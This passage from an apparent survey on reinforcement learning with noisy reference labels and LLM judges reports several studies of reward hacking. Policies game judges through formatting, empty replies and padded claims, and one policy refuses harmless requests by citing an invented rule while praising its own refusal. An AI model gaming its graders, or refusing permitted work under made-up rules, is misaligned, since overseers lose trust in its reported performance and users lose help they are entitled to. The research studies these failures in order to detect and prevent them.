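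Gupta and Joshi reconcile the literature by separating random errors from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. This distinction works well for Lv and colleagues and Zhu and Kang, who corrupted different things, but it can't resolve the disagreement with Shao and colleagues, who used the same kind of label.

### Tolerance in other models and subjects

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the same kind of wrong label on more models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles, and replaced some of the reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer.

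Most models did about as well with up to 30% wrong reference answers as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects when 50% or more were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Zhu and Kang's claim that no level of noise is safe can be consistent with a finding of "about as well", because a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is small enough to miss on a graph of training curves. The true noise levels may also be lower than stated. If 16.4% of the answers Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong were correct, as in the DeepScaleR labels, about 59% of the reference answers at their 70% setting would be wrong.

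Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest why the models differ. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many reference answers were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Even when the reference answers were correct, many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama was memorizing answers. They then pretrained Llama3.2-3B further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning. After that, the model improved under reinforcement learning even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong.

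A result from a single Qwen model is a poor guide to other models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model.

### Why random keys did harm

Zhu and Kang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random answers, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000. After two passes through the data, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than the untrained model's. This is surprising because random answers should almost never match a rollout, and an answer that matches no rollout has no effect on training.

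The rare matches could still do harm, because GRPO favors unusual answers when the key is random. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 30, and 12 of 16 rollouts give it. The other four give 20, 25, 40 and 60. Each of these five numbers is equally likely to be the random key.

| Random key | Each correct rollout | Wrong rollout that matches | Each other wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.58 | none | −1.73 |
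| 20, 25, 40 or 60 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |

A correct rollout gets an average advantage of −0.09 across the five possible keys, and a wrong one gets +0.27. Training therefore moves the policy away from its most common answer, which is usually its best one. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation gives a large advantage to a rollout that is the only one to match the key. Without that division, both averages are exactly zero.

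In this example, a random key matches one of the five answers 0.5% of the time, so with 64 questions per step, about a quarter of the steps contain a match. But questions without a match contribute nothing, and Zhu and Kang used no KL penalty to pull the policy back. The process can also reinforce itself. If the policy starts giving 16 different whole numbers, the chance of a match rises to 1.6% per question, and nearly two thirds of the steps contain one. Problems whose true answer is a fraction make the damage worse, because a whole-number key can reward only wrong answers to them.

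Zhu and Kang didn't test this explanation. A simple test would be to train with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the explanation is right, random keys should do much less harm.

Yang and colleagues came closer to testing keys that no rollout matches by replacing correct keys with strings that the model was very unlikely to write. With 90% of the keys replaced, Qwen3-4B-Base still improved from 24.8% to 36.2% on average over six mathematics benchmarks. This agrees with the theory, because the unmatched keys wasted rollouts but didn't stop the model from learning from the remaining 10%. The random-key experiment had no correct keys to outweigh the accidental matches.

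### Human errors in database questions

Wrong labels from a model may be unusually harmful, because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Zhu and Kang therefore also studied errors made by people, using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. A rollout earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference.

Researchers took 600 training examples at random. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 examples (62%). They then trained five models separately on the original and corrected sets, and tested them on questions that others had already corrected. The models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters and included Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two Qwen models. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

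This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiments because the errors are real and the loss appears in several model families. But it doesn't show how the errors cause the loss. Some of the faulty queries probably rewarded wrong rollouts, while others may have matched nothing and wasted the example. Training on only the 228 examples that needed no correction would help separate these effects. If that worked as well as training on all 600 corrected examples, the faulty queries must have misled the models. If it worked no better than training on the original set, the loss would come mostly from having fewer usable examples.

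### Algorithms that failed to recover the loss

Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO on mathematics data with 50% wrong labels. Two were Dr. GRPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction, for which they supplied the true error rate. The other three work as follows:

- DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal and lets probabilities rise by up to 28% in one step, while keeping the limit on falls at 20%.
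- TIS uses DAPO's settings and also corrects for differences between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them.
- SAPO replaces the fixed clipping limits with adaptive ones.

None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. None improved pass@k. On BIRD, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1% to 16.3% below those trained on corrected examples, and the correction worsened results for one model.

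Discarding groups with equal rewards couldn't have helped much, because it keeps the harmful questions, where some rollouts match the wrong label.

The results are weaker evidence about clipping, because the algorithm made only one update for each batch of rollouts in Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs. When the algorithm computes that update, the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts, so no probability has changed yet and the clipping limits don't apply. Shao and colleagues used the same setup to switch clipping off. DAPO's and SAPO's changes to the limits therefore had almost no opportunity to affect training. A fair test would need several updates per batch.

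### Replacing labels during training

Yang and colleagues try to correct the labels instead of adjusting the update. Their method, Online Label Refinement, relies on the fact that training on correctly labeled questions at first also makes the model answer mislabeled questions correctly more often.

The method uses the original labels for the first few passes through the data. It then replaces a question's label with the policy's most common answer if two conditions hold: the share of rollouts giving the most common answer has been rising over time, and the current answer was also the most common one in most earlier passes.

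Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems with two kinds of wrong label. The unmatched labels were the improbable strings described above, and the matched labels were wrong answers from the policy's current rollouts. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8% before this training.

| Wrong labels | Unmatched, GRPO | Unmatched, with replacement | Matched, GRPO | Matched, with replacement |
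|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Replacement helped in every row, by an average of 3.6 points with unmatched labels and 3.9 with matched ones. In the run with 50% matched wrong labels, more than 90% of the replacement labels were correct. The individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. With matched labels, for instance, the method did better with 50% wrong labels than with 30%, probably by chance.

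With half the labels wrong, plain GRPO scored slightly below the 36.9% reached by a method that ignores the labels and rewards agreement with the policy's own majority answer.

These gains don't show that the method would work on Zhu and Kang's labels, because the noise is different. Yang and colleagues' matched labels come from the current policy, so a question's wrong label can change during training while the right answer stays the same. Zhu and Kang's labels are fixed, and each one began as the model's most common answer. Training rewards that answer, so it should make up a growing share of the rollouts and remain the most common. The wrong label would then meet both conditions for being trusted, and the method would keep it. Yang and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that the policy starts out preferring the right answer.

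*DE-Venus* (2026) describes a stricter version that also requires the new answer to reach a minimum level of reliability and to beat the current label by a set margin. This should prevent some hasty replacements. It doesn't help when the wrong label is already more common than the right answer, unless learning from other questions first makes the right answer more common.

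## Cases in which the policy exploited the judge

If a judge compares rollouts with reference answers, the policy can earn reward by misleading the judge, even when every reference is correct.

### A jump from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident while testing ways to combine rewards. Su trained four models with GRPO on four mixes of questions each, 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. GPT-4o, given the reference answer, scored each rollout 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

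Su tracked all the runs on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o graded this test too. In one run, the model scored around 5% for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its SimpleQA score rose to about 95% and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

The jump looked too sudden to be learning, so Su searched the answers for the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 of 150 SimpleQA answers (31.3%), but only 7 of those 47 contained either. Of all 150 answers, 10 did (6.7%), compared with 12 before training, so training had not made the answers more accurate. (The post's summary wrongly applies the 6.7% to the accepted answers alone.) Su doesn't explain why the final score of 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

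The layout of the model's answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of made-up background, compared with at most 13%. GPT-4o graded consistently, as five gradings of the same SimpleQA answers all gave scores between 32% and 34%.

Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This suggests that layout alone sways the judge, though the reformatting model may also have corrected some answers. Searching the reformatted answers for the references would have shown whether it did. Su adds that the exploiting model barely gained from reformatting because it had already learned the style the judge scores highest. It barely gained in three of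 the four tests, but its score rose by 10 points in the fourth.

The SimpleQA questions were new to the model, but the judge was the same one used in training, so a trick that had earned reward in training also raised the test score.

### Why the other runs looked normal

Only four of the 16 runs, those that used HotpotQA alone, based the reward entirely on GPT-4o's comparison with a reference. Four others used only mathematics, and eight mixed HotpotQA and mathematics with questions that the model should decline to answer. Su didn't test why the policy exploited the judge in only one of the four HotpotQA runs.

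Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a likely explanation. A policy can learn a trick only if it already uses it now and then and the judge accepts it. If the policy produces $N$ rollouts per step, uses the trick in a fraction $\hat p$ of them, and the judge accepts the trick at rate $\text{FPR}$, the expected number of rewards for the trick is

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}.$$

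With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 1% of them and works 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One that appears in 4% and works 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the policy should learn the more common trick first.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to give 14 kinds of worthless reply at different rates, then trained it on mathematics against judges that were given the reference answers. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In three control runs without worthless replies in the fine-tuning data, no trick spread within 300 steps. The original model had used such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 sampled replies.

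All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a worthless reply that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only rollout in its group to get a reward. An accepted trick got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

The other models in Su's experiment may have used headings and invented background less often. Lyu and colleagues also found that the time until exploitation is roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By that rule, the jump at step 400 would have come at about step 890 if HotpotQA questions had made up 45% of the mix. But their experiments used one small model and replies with no real content, so the rule may not apply to a gradual change in layout.

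### Replies with no content

When one of their own training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered that judges accept replies with no substance. The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many contained only a statement that a solution would follow. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these replies even though it was given the reference answer.

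The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten replies that contained no answer, using questions from five datasets. Some replies were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock opening phrases. The judges received the question and the reference answer with each reply.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
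| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a judge's tendency to accept empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B's judgments of normal answers closely matched people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty replies.

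Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge in the last row on the 160,000 verdicts that Su, Yu and colleagues had collected for *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, plus 20,000 replies cut off after the first sentence and all labeled wrong. The new judge still agreed with people on normal answers (kappa 0.90). Most of the protection came from the original verdicts, since a judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty replies. The added examples mattered most in the worst case, where they lowered the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

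Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes gave mixed results. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better in mathematics than in general reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A judge also often needs to see a general reasoning question to assess the answer.

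Making a judge more accurate can make it easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to recognize correct answers that a matcher had rejected. The share it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the policy began to earn rewards with single symbols and long strings of nonsense. This didn't happen with the original judge. Lyu and colleagues later tested both judges on two empty replies. The fine-tuned judge accepted the first on 63% of problems and the second on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

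### Judge errors and rubric errors

A high score for an empty reply is plainly the judge's mistake, but a high score for a poor longer reply could also come from a bad standard that the judge applied correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate these two causes. Their judges saw a rubric instead of a reference answer, although the rubrics came from a collection that generates its criteria from reference responses.

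Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same replies with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly counted as met by the training judge that all three outside models rejected.

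With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were not in the reply, or accepted content that was only on the same broad topic as the criterion.

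To find errors in the rubrics, the researchers had the three outside models compare the original model's replies with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. The outside models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they could not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

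The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded replies for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on checking that a claim was true. This explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers didn't retrain with a better-balanced rubric. The judges in the comparison without rubrics were also language models, so doctors or scientists might not have agreed with them.

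### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their judges only the user's instruction and the reply, with no reference answer. They used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the small judges and had the large model score the results.

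The table shows how well four of the small judges agreed with the large one (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies they trained.

| Training judge | Agreement with the large judge | Policies' scores from the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, learned to reason by trial and error | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
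| 8B, learned from the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Judges that didn't reason eventually gave nearly every policy top marks, while the large judge's scores for the same policies fell. Bigger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Agreement with the large judge was a poor predictor of whether a judge would resist exploitation, because the judge with a rubric had the highest agreement and the policies still exploited that judge.

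The fourth judge, which had seemed to solve the problem, gave high scores to a policy that had learned to refuse harmless requests. The policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a smaller judge of the same kind, cited an invented rule that forbade the request and then added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers discovered this strategy when they read the replies, and found it in all of the more than 100 they inspected. They rewrote the fourth judge's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but the scores stayed high.

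The trick also worked on a second judge, though both judges are OpenAI models. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This benchmark resembles an anchor reward, because the judge compares every reply with a fixed reply from another model. A sensible anchor therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will detect a useless answer. A judge that checks for agreement with a reference might have done better, since a refusal contains none of the reference's content, but the study didn't test this.

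### What the reference leaves out

If a reference is incomplete, the policy can exploit the reward even when the judge applies the reference correctly. The reference for the earlier Moon question was "The Moon spins once in each orbit of the Earth." Suppose a reply repeats this and adds that the far side therefore never gets sunlight. This is false, because the far side gets as much sunlight as the near side. But the reference doesn't mention sunlight, so a judge that only checks for agreement would give the reply full marks.

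If extra claims carry no penalty, a policy can raise its average reward by adding more of them. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each extra claim has a 5% chance of meeting one that the reply had missed. Each claim then adds 0.005 to the average reward, even if one in five is false. A penalty of 0.03 per false claim would subtract an average of 0.006 per extra claim, so padding would lower the reward. But the judge would have to identify the false claims without help from the rubric.

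In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, replies became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. A confident tone can also become more common, because a reference answer states facts and rarely shows how much doubt a good reply should express.

Shi and colleagues' instruction to mark down material beyond the reference discourages useful explanations as well as padding. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on one template that meets every criterion. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it still doesn't penalize faults that the rubric omits.

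Comparing a reply with an anchor is less restrictive, because the judge can consider everything in both. But where the anchor doesn't address a point, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge and preferences, including any bias toward headings or long answers. When Reflection trained Beam, the policy also exploited the judges.

Su's case had a different cause. The judge only had to detect that the model's answer differed from the reference, and it failed to. HotpotQA's reference answers are short and complete, so a fuller reference wouldn't have helped.

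### Better judges and independent checks

Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt for judging only whether the two answers mean the same thing. None of the many later runs showed exploitation. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because 11 of the 12 runs trained with the old prompt had shown none either. Repeating the Qwen3-4B run several times with each prompt would be a better test.

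In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one. But larger judges don't always make fewer such errors. Among the Qwen2.5 judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and fairly low false positive rates, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty replies.

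The kind of judge may matter more. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also tested a judge that gives its verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a reply could influence. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, where the judges that gave direct scores were the easiest to exploit, but the tasks were very different. The judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared short mathematical answers with a reference, while Liu and colleagues' judges rated open-ended replies without one.

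Asking the same judge several times does little to correct a consistent bias. In Su's case, GPT-4o graded 95% to 97% of the answers the same way all five times. Models from different companies may be less likely to share a weakness, but Liu and colleagues' results don't test this, because GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI.

A check that plays no part in the reward can at least show when to stop training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o to grade answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, and the exploitation showed up as a gap between GPT-4o's scores and the training reward. Su's search for the reference answers took less compute and worked just as well, but it is only possible when the answers are short.

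Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much lower a probability it assigned to the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the outside models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. But the gap measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't reveal flaws in the rubric itself.

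Liu and colleagues' independent check failed because the policy fooled the large judge as well. They learned what the policy was doing only by reading its replies.

### Bounded rewards centered on a reference

Another remedy changes how training uses the score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deals with trained reward models, whose scores have no upper limit. A policy that exploits a flaw in such a model can score far higher than any good reply would.

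Their method, PAR, compares the score $r$ of a rollout with the scores of $M$ reference replies to the same question:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big).$$

These references are replies sampled from the model before reinforcement learning, not expert answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the probability that the rollout beats that reply, so PAR is a comparison reward with the reward model as judge.

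The reward always lies between 0 and 1. Raising the score from equal to a reference's to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004. The same flattening makes an easily beaten anchor uninformative, but here it is useful because it removes most of the gain from extreme scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces reward hacking to the highest scores, where a reward model can't reliably distinguish excellent replies from very good ones.

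Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared PAR with seven other remedies. The table gives selected results after one pass through the data. The win rate, judged by DeepSeek-V3, compares each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning and corrects for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to a band around its running mean | 0.0% |
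| Score from five reward models averaged into one | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the limit depends on the running mean of the policy's scores. As those scores rise, the limit rises too, while the reference replies' scores stay fixed.

PAR mainly keeps a good policy from getting worse. It did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint, so stopping an ordinary run at the right moment could work nearly as well. PAR makes the timing easier because the policy stays good for longer.

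The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's second network, which predicts very large rewards poorly and which GRPO lacks. GRPO's normalization may also undo part of the flattening. If a group has two rollouts that score 5 and 6 points above the reference, their PAR rewards differ by only 0.004, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

PAR also couldn't have prevented the cases described earlier, because their rewards were already bounded. Su's judge gave 0 or 1, Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric scores ran from 0 to 1, and Liu and colleagues' judges gave at most 9. A bound limits how much a policy can gain from an inflated score, but a judge that accepts a worthless reply still gives it the maximum score.

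## Reports from production training runs

Most experiments described so far trained small models for research. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which Reflection published in November 2026, covers the training of a 501-billion-parameter model for public release. It describes three recipes for the conversation reward, two that fell short and one that worked.

Reflection first trained two specialist models, one mainly for programming and other long tasks, and one for conversation, accuracy and safety. Only the conversational specialist trained against anchors. The released model then learned to match the specialists' next-word probabilities on its own rollouts. It got no reward at this stage, but it could still have copied any habit the conversational specialist had learned by exploiting the judge.

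### Beam's conversation reward

The prompts were general-knowledge and advice questions from public collections, cut to the user's first message. The judge compared each rollout's final answer with the prompt's fixed anchor on nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. It then gave one of the five verdicts that set the reward.

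Judges often favor whichever reply they see first, so Reflection kept the order of rollout and anchor the same for all rollouts to a prompt. Suppose the verdicts are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the bias raises every rollout by one level. Four rollouts that deserve 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 then get 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages stay the same. If the order varied within the group, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the bias would raise some rollouts and not others. A fixed order doesn't help at the top of the scale, though, because a rollout that deserves 1 can't go higher and would tie with one that deserves 0.75.

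The judge was also biased toward longer replies, so Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer and a separate penalty for reasoning.

Comparing replies with an anchor worked better than pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each reply on its own. Pointwise scores covered only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would spread them out again, but it would also magnify the judge's random errors. A narrow range also gives the length penalty more influence. Suppose the longer of two replies is better by 0.4 and receives an extra length penalty of 0.15. Its reward is still higher by 0.25. If pointwise scoring shrinks the difference in quality to 0.1, the same penalty makes its reward lower by 0.05.

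Reflection also tried the judge's numerical strength of preference instead of five verdicts. That signal saturated during training and gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent improvements.

A reference can make pointwise scores more useful without a direct comparison. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge scores the rollout and a reference report separately on the same rubric. The reference only calibrates the scores, so a report with a different structure can still outscore it. Without the reference, about half of the responses scored close to 1.

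### Choosing and screening the anchors

Reflection set the difficulty of the task by choosing which model wrote the anchors. Weak models' anchors saturated early and mid-sized models' anchors saturated later, which fits the variance argument.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* also relates the spread of rewards to the speed of learning. If $R$ is the mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation within a group, then

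$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. The equation follows from GRPO's update, which changes a rollout's log-probability in proportion to $(r-R)/\sigma_R$. The mean reward therefore grows in proportion to the average of $(r-R)^2/\sigma_R$, which is $\sigma_R$.

Reflection fitted the constant on one run and predicted the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. These runs covered many kinds of reward, so they don't test anchors in particular. They do suggest a way to compare candidate anchors that takes little compute: score some groups against each one before training and measure the spread. That wouldn't show how long the spread lasts, and some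 of it could be noise from the judge.

Reflection also screened the anchors for factual errors. Several models wrote candidates for each prompt, and Reflection considered them in a fixed order of priority. It kept the first candidate that passed two checks, one of its individual claims and one of whether its information was current. Reflection dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed both.

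If the judge treats a false statement in the anchor as true, it may mark down a rollout for contradicting that statement. If the judge detects the error, the anchor becomes easier to beat. The screening addresses both problems, but it probably makes the anchors vary more in strength, because some prompts get a candidate from a model lower in the order.

### Three recipes

Reflection tracked the conversational specialist with a second judge that was not used in the reward. This judge compared the specialist's replies to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six other models, ranging from weak to strong. Reflection converted the results into Elo scores, which are based on the Bradley-Terry model, and set GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, at 1,000.

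| Recipe | Main change | Elo score during training |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | Peaked early, then collapsed |
| Second | Stronger judge and anchors | Stopped rising early |
| Final | Fixes for reward hacks | Rose throughout |

The first recipe collapsed because the policy exploited its judge.

Training on tasks in which a simulated user left out information, so that the model had to ask for it, led the specialist to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. To correct this, Reflection added two graders to the conversation reward. One penalized unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation, and the other penalized withholding content, such as through unwarranted refusals or requests for clarification in place of an answer. Penalizing only one of these opposite faults could have pushed the policy toward the other.

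Each grader produced a factor that multiplied the reward. If both factors were 0.8, for example, a reward of 0.75 would drop to 0.6 when one grader flagged the reply and to 0.48 when both did. Reflection weighted each flag according to how often human labels confirmed it. Unnecessary questions became less common.

Reflection also forecast which habits would spread. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the rollouts show a habit, and their rewards are $g$ standard deviations above those of the other rollouts. The log-odds $L$ of the habit then change at the rate

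$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

If the judge doesn't reward a habit, the habit's $g$ is zero and its frequency doesn't change. When two habits have the same positive $g$, the log-odds of one found in half of the rollouts rise about five times as fast as those of one found in 5%. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy tends to learn tricks it already uses. Reflection used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes against rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

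The three recipes don't show how much the stronger anchors helped, because Reflection replaced the judge and the anchors at the same time. The stronger judge is the likelier reason the collapse didn't recur, since the policy had been exploiting the old judge. The second recipe also shows that a stronger judge and anchors weren't enough for steady progress.

The starting model also changed during the project. Successive rounds of supervised fine-tuning raised its Elo score before reinforcement learning by about 100 points, which raised its implied win rate against GLM 5.2 from 24% to 37%. In a cleaner comparison, Reflection rewrote the reasoning in the fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the starting score, but the score rose much faster under an identical reinforcement-learning recipe. The starting model can therefore strongly affect the speed of learning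 even when the anchors and judge stay the same. To isolate the effect of the anchors, Reflection would have to train the same starting model twice with the final judge, once against the old anchors and once against the new ones.

### Checking the judges against people

Every two weeks, Reflection collected human ratings of replies to 200–300 prompts. The replies came from its latest checkpoints and from comparable outside models. Five people rated each pair of replies, and Reflection used the mean of the three ratings that agreed most as the label. It then used the labels to recalibrate the training judge and the Elo judge.

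Coverage had the most influence on people's preferences when the checkpoints were weak, but focus became more important as the model improved. A judge calibrated only on the early labels could have kept rewarding fuller answers after people had begun to want more selective ones.

The Elo judge agreed with the labels more closely than the human raters agreed with one another. But the labels were easier to agree with than an individual rater, because each label was the mean of three similar ratings. Such a mean is less noisy than one person's rating and leaves out the two people who disagreed most.

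The finished Beam model scored about 1,044. The Elo judge predicted that it would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. A match this close must be partly luck, since the measured win rate would have a standard error of 2.9 points if the human test had 300 independent comparisons. The result is still good evidence that Beam's score doesn't come mainly from exploiting the Elo judge, because a large exploit would have opened a gap between the two figures.

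### When guessing pays

For factual questions, the judge compared Beam's answer with a gold answer. Reflection generated the questions from web documents in the pretraining data. One question is about the year the photographer Herman Leonard opened a studio in Greenwich Village, and its gold answer is 1948. Filters removed questions that had several valid answers, depended on the date, rested on a false premise or couldn't be answered from the source document. Reflection also verified the gold answers by web search.

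A correct answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, so it pays only when

$$p > 0.5.$$

A policy should answer when it is 80% likely to be right and abstain when it is 30% likely to be right. If abstaining earned 0, as it does with an ordinary matching reward, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would be worth making.

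Half credit for abstaining changes the effect of a wrong gold answer. Suppose six of eight rollouts give the true answer and two abstain.

| Gold answer | Reward for the true answer | Reward for abstaining | Advantage, true answer | Advantage, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

A wrong reference answer does harm here even though no rollout matches it, because it trains the policy to abstain on a question it can answer correctly. This makes the search check especially valuable.

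The model rarely abstained at first, so Reflection prepared it for this reward by making two thirds of the fine-tuning examples for this skill abstentions. To choose questions for reinforcement learning, Reflection scored 16 answers to each candidate question and discarded the question if all the rewards were equal. It sorted the rest into five bands by mean reward and drew the same number from each. In the low-reward bands, it required at least one abstention per question.

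An earlier version of the reward had five levels, from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Reflection abandoned it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this.

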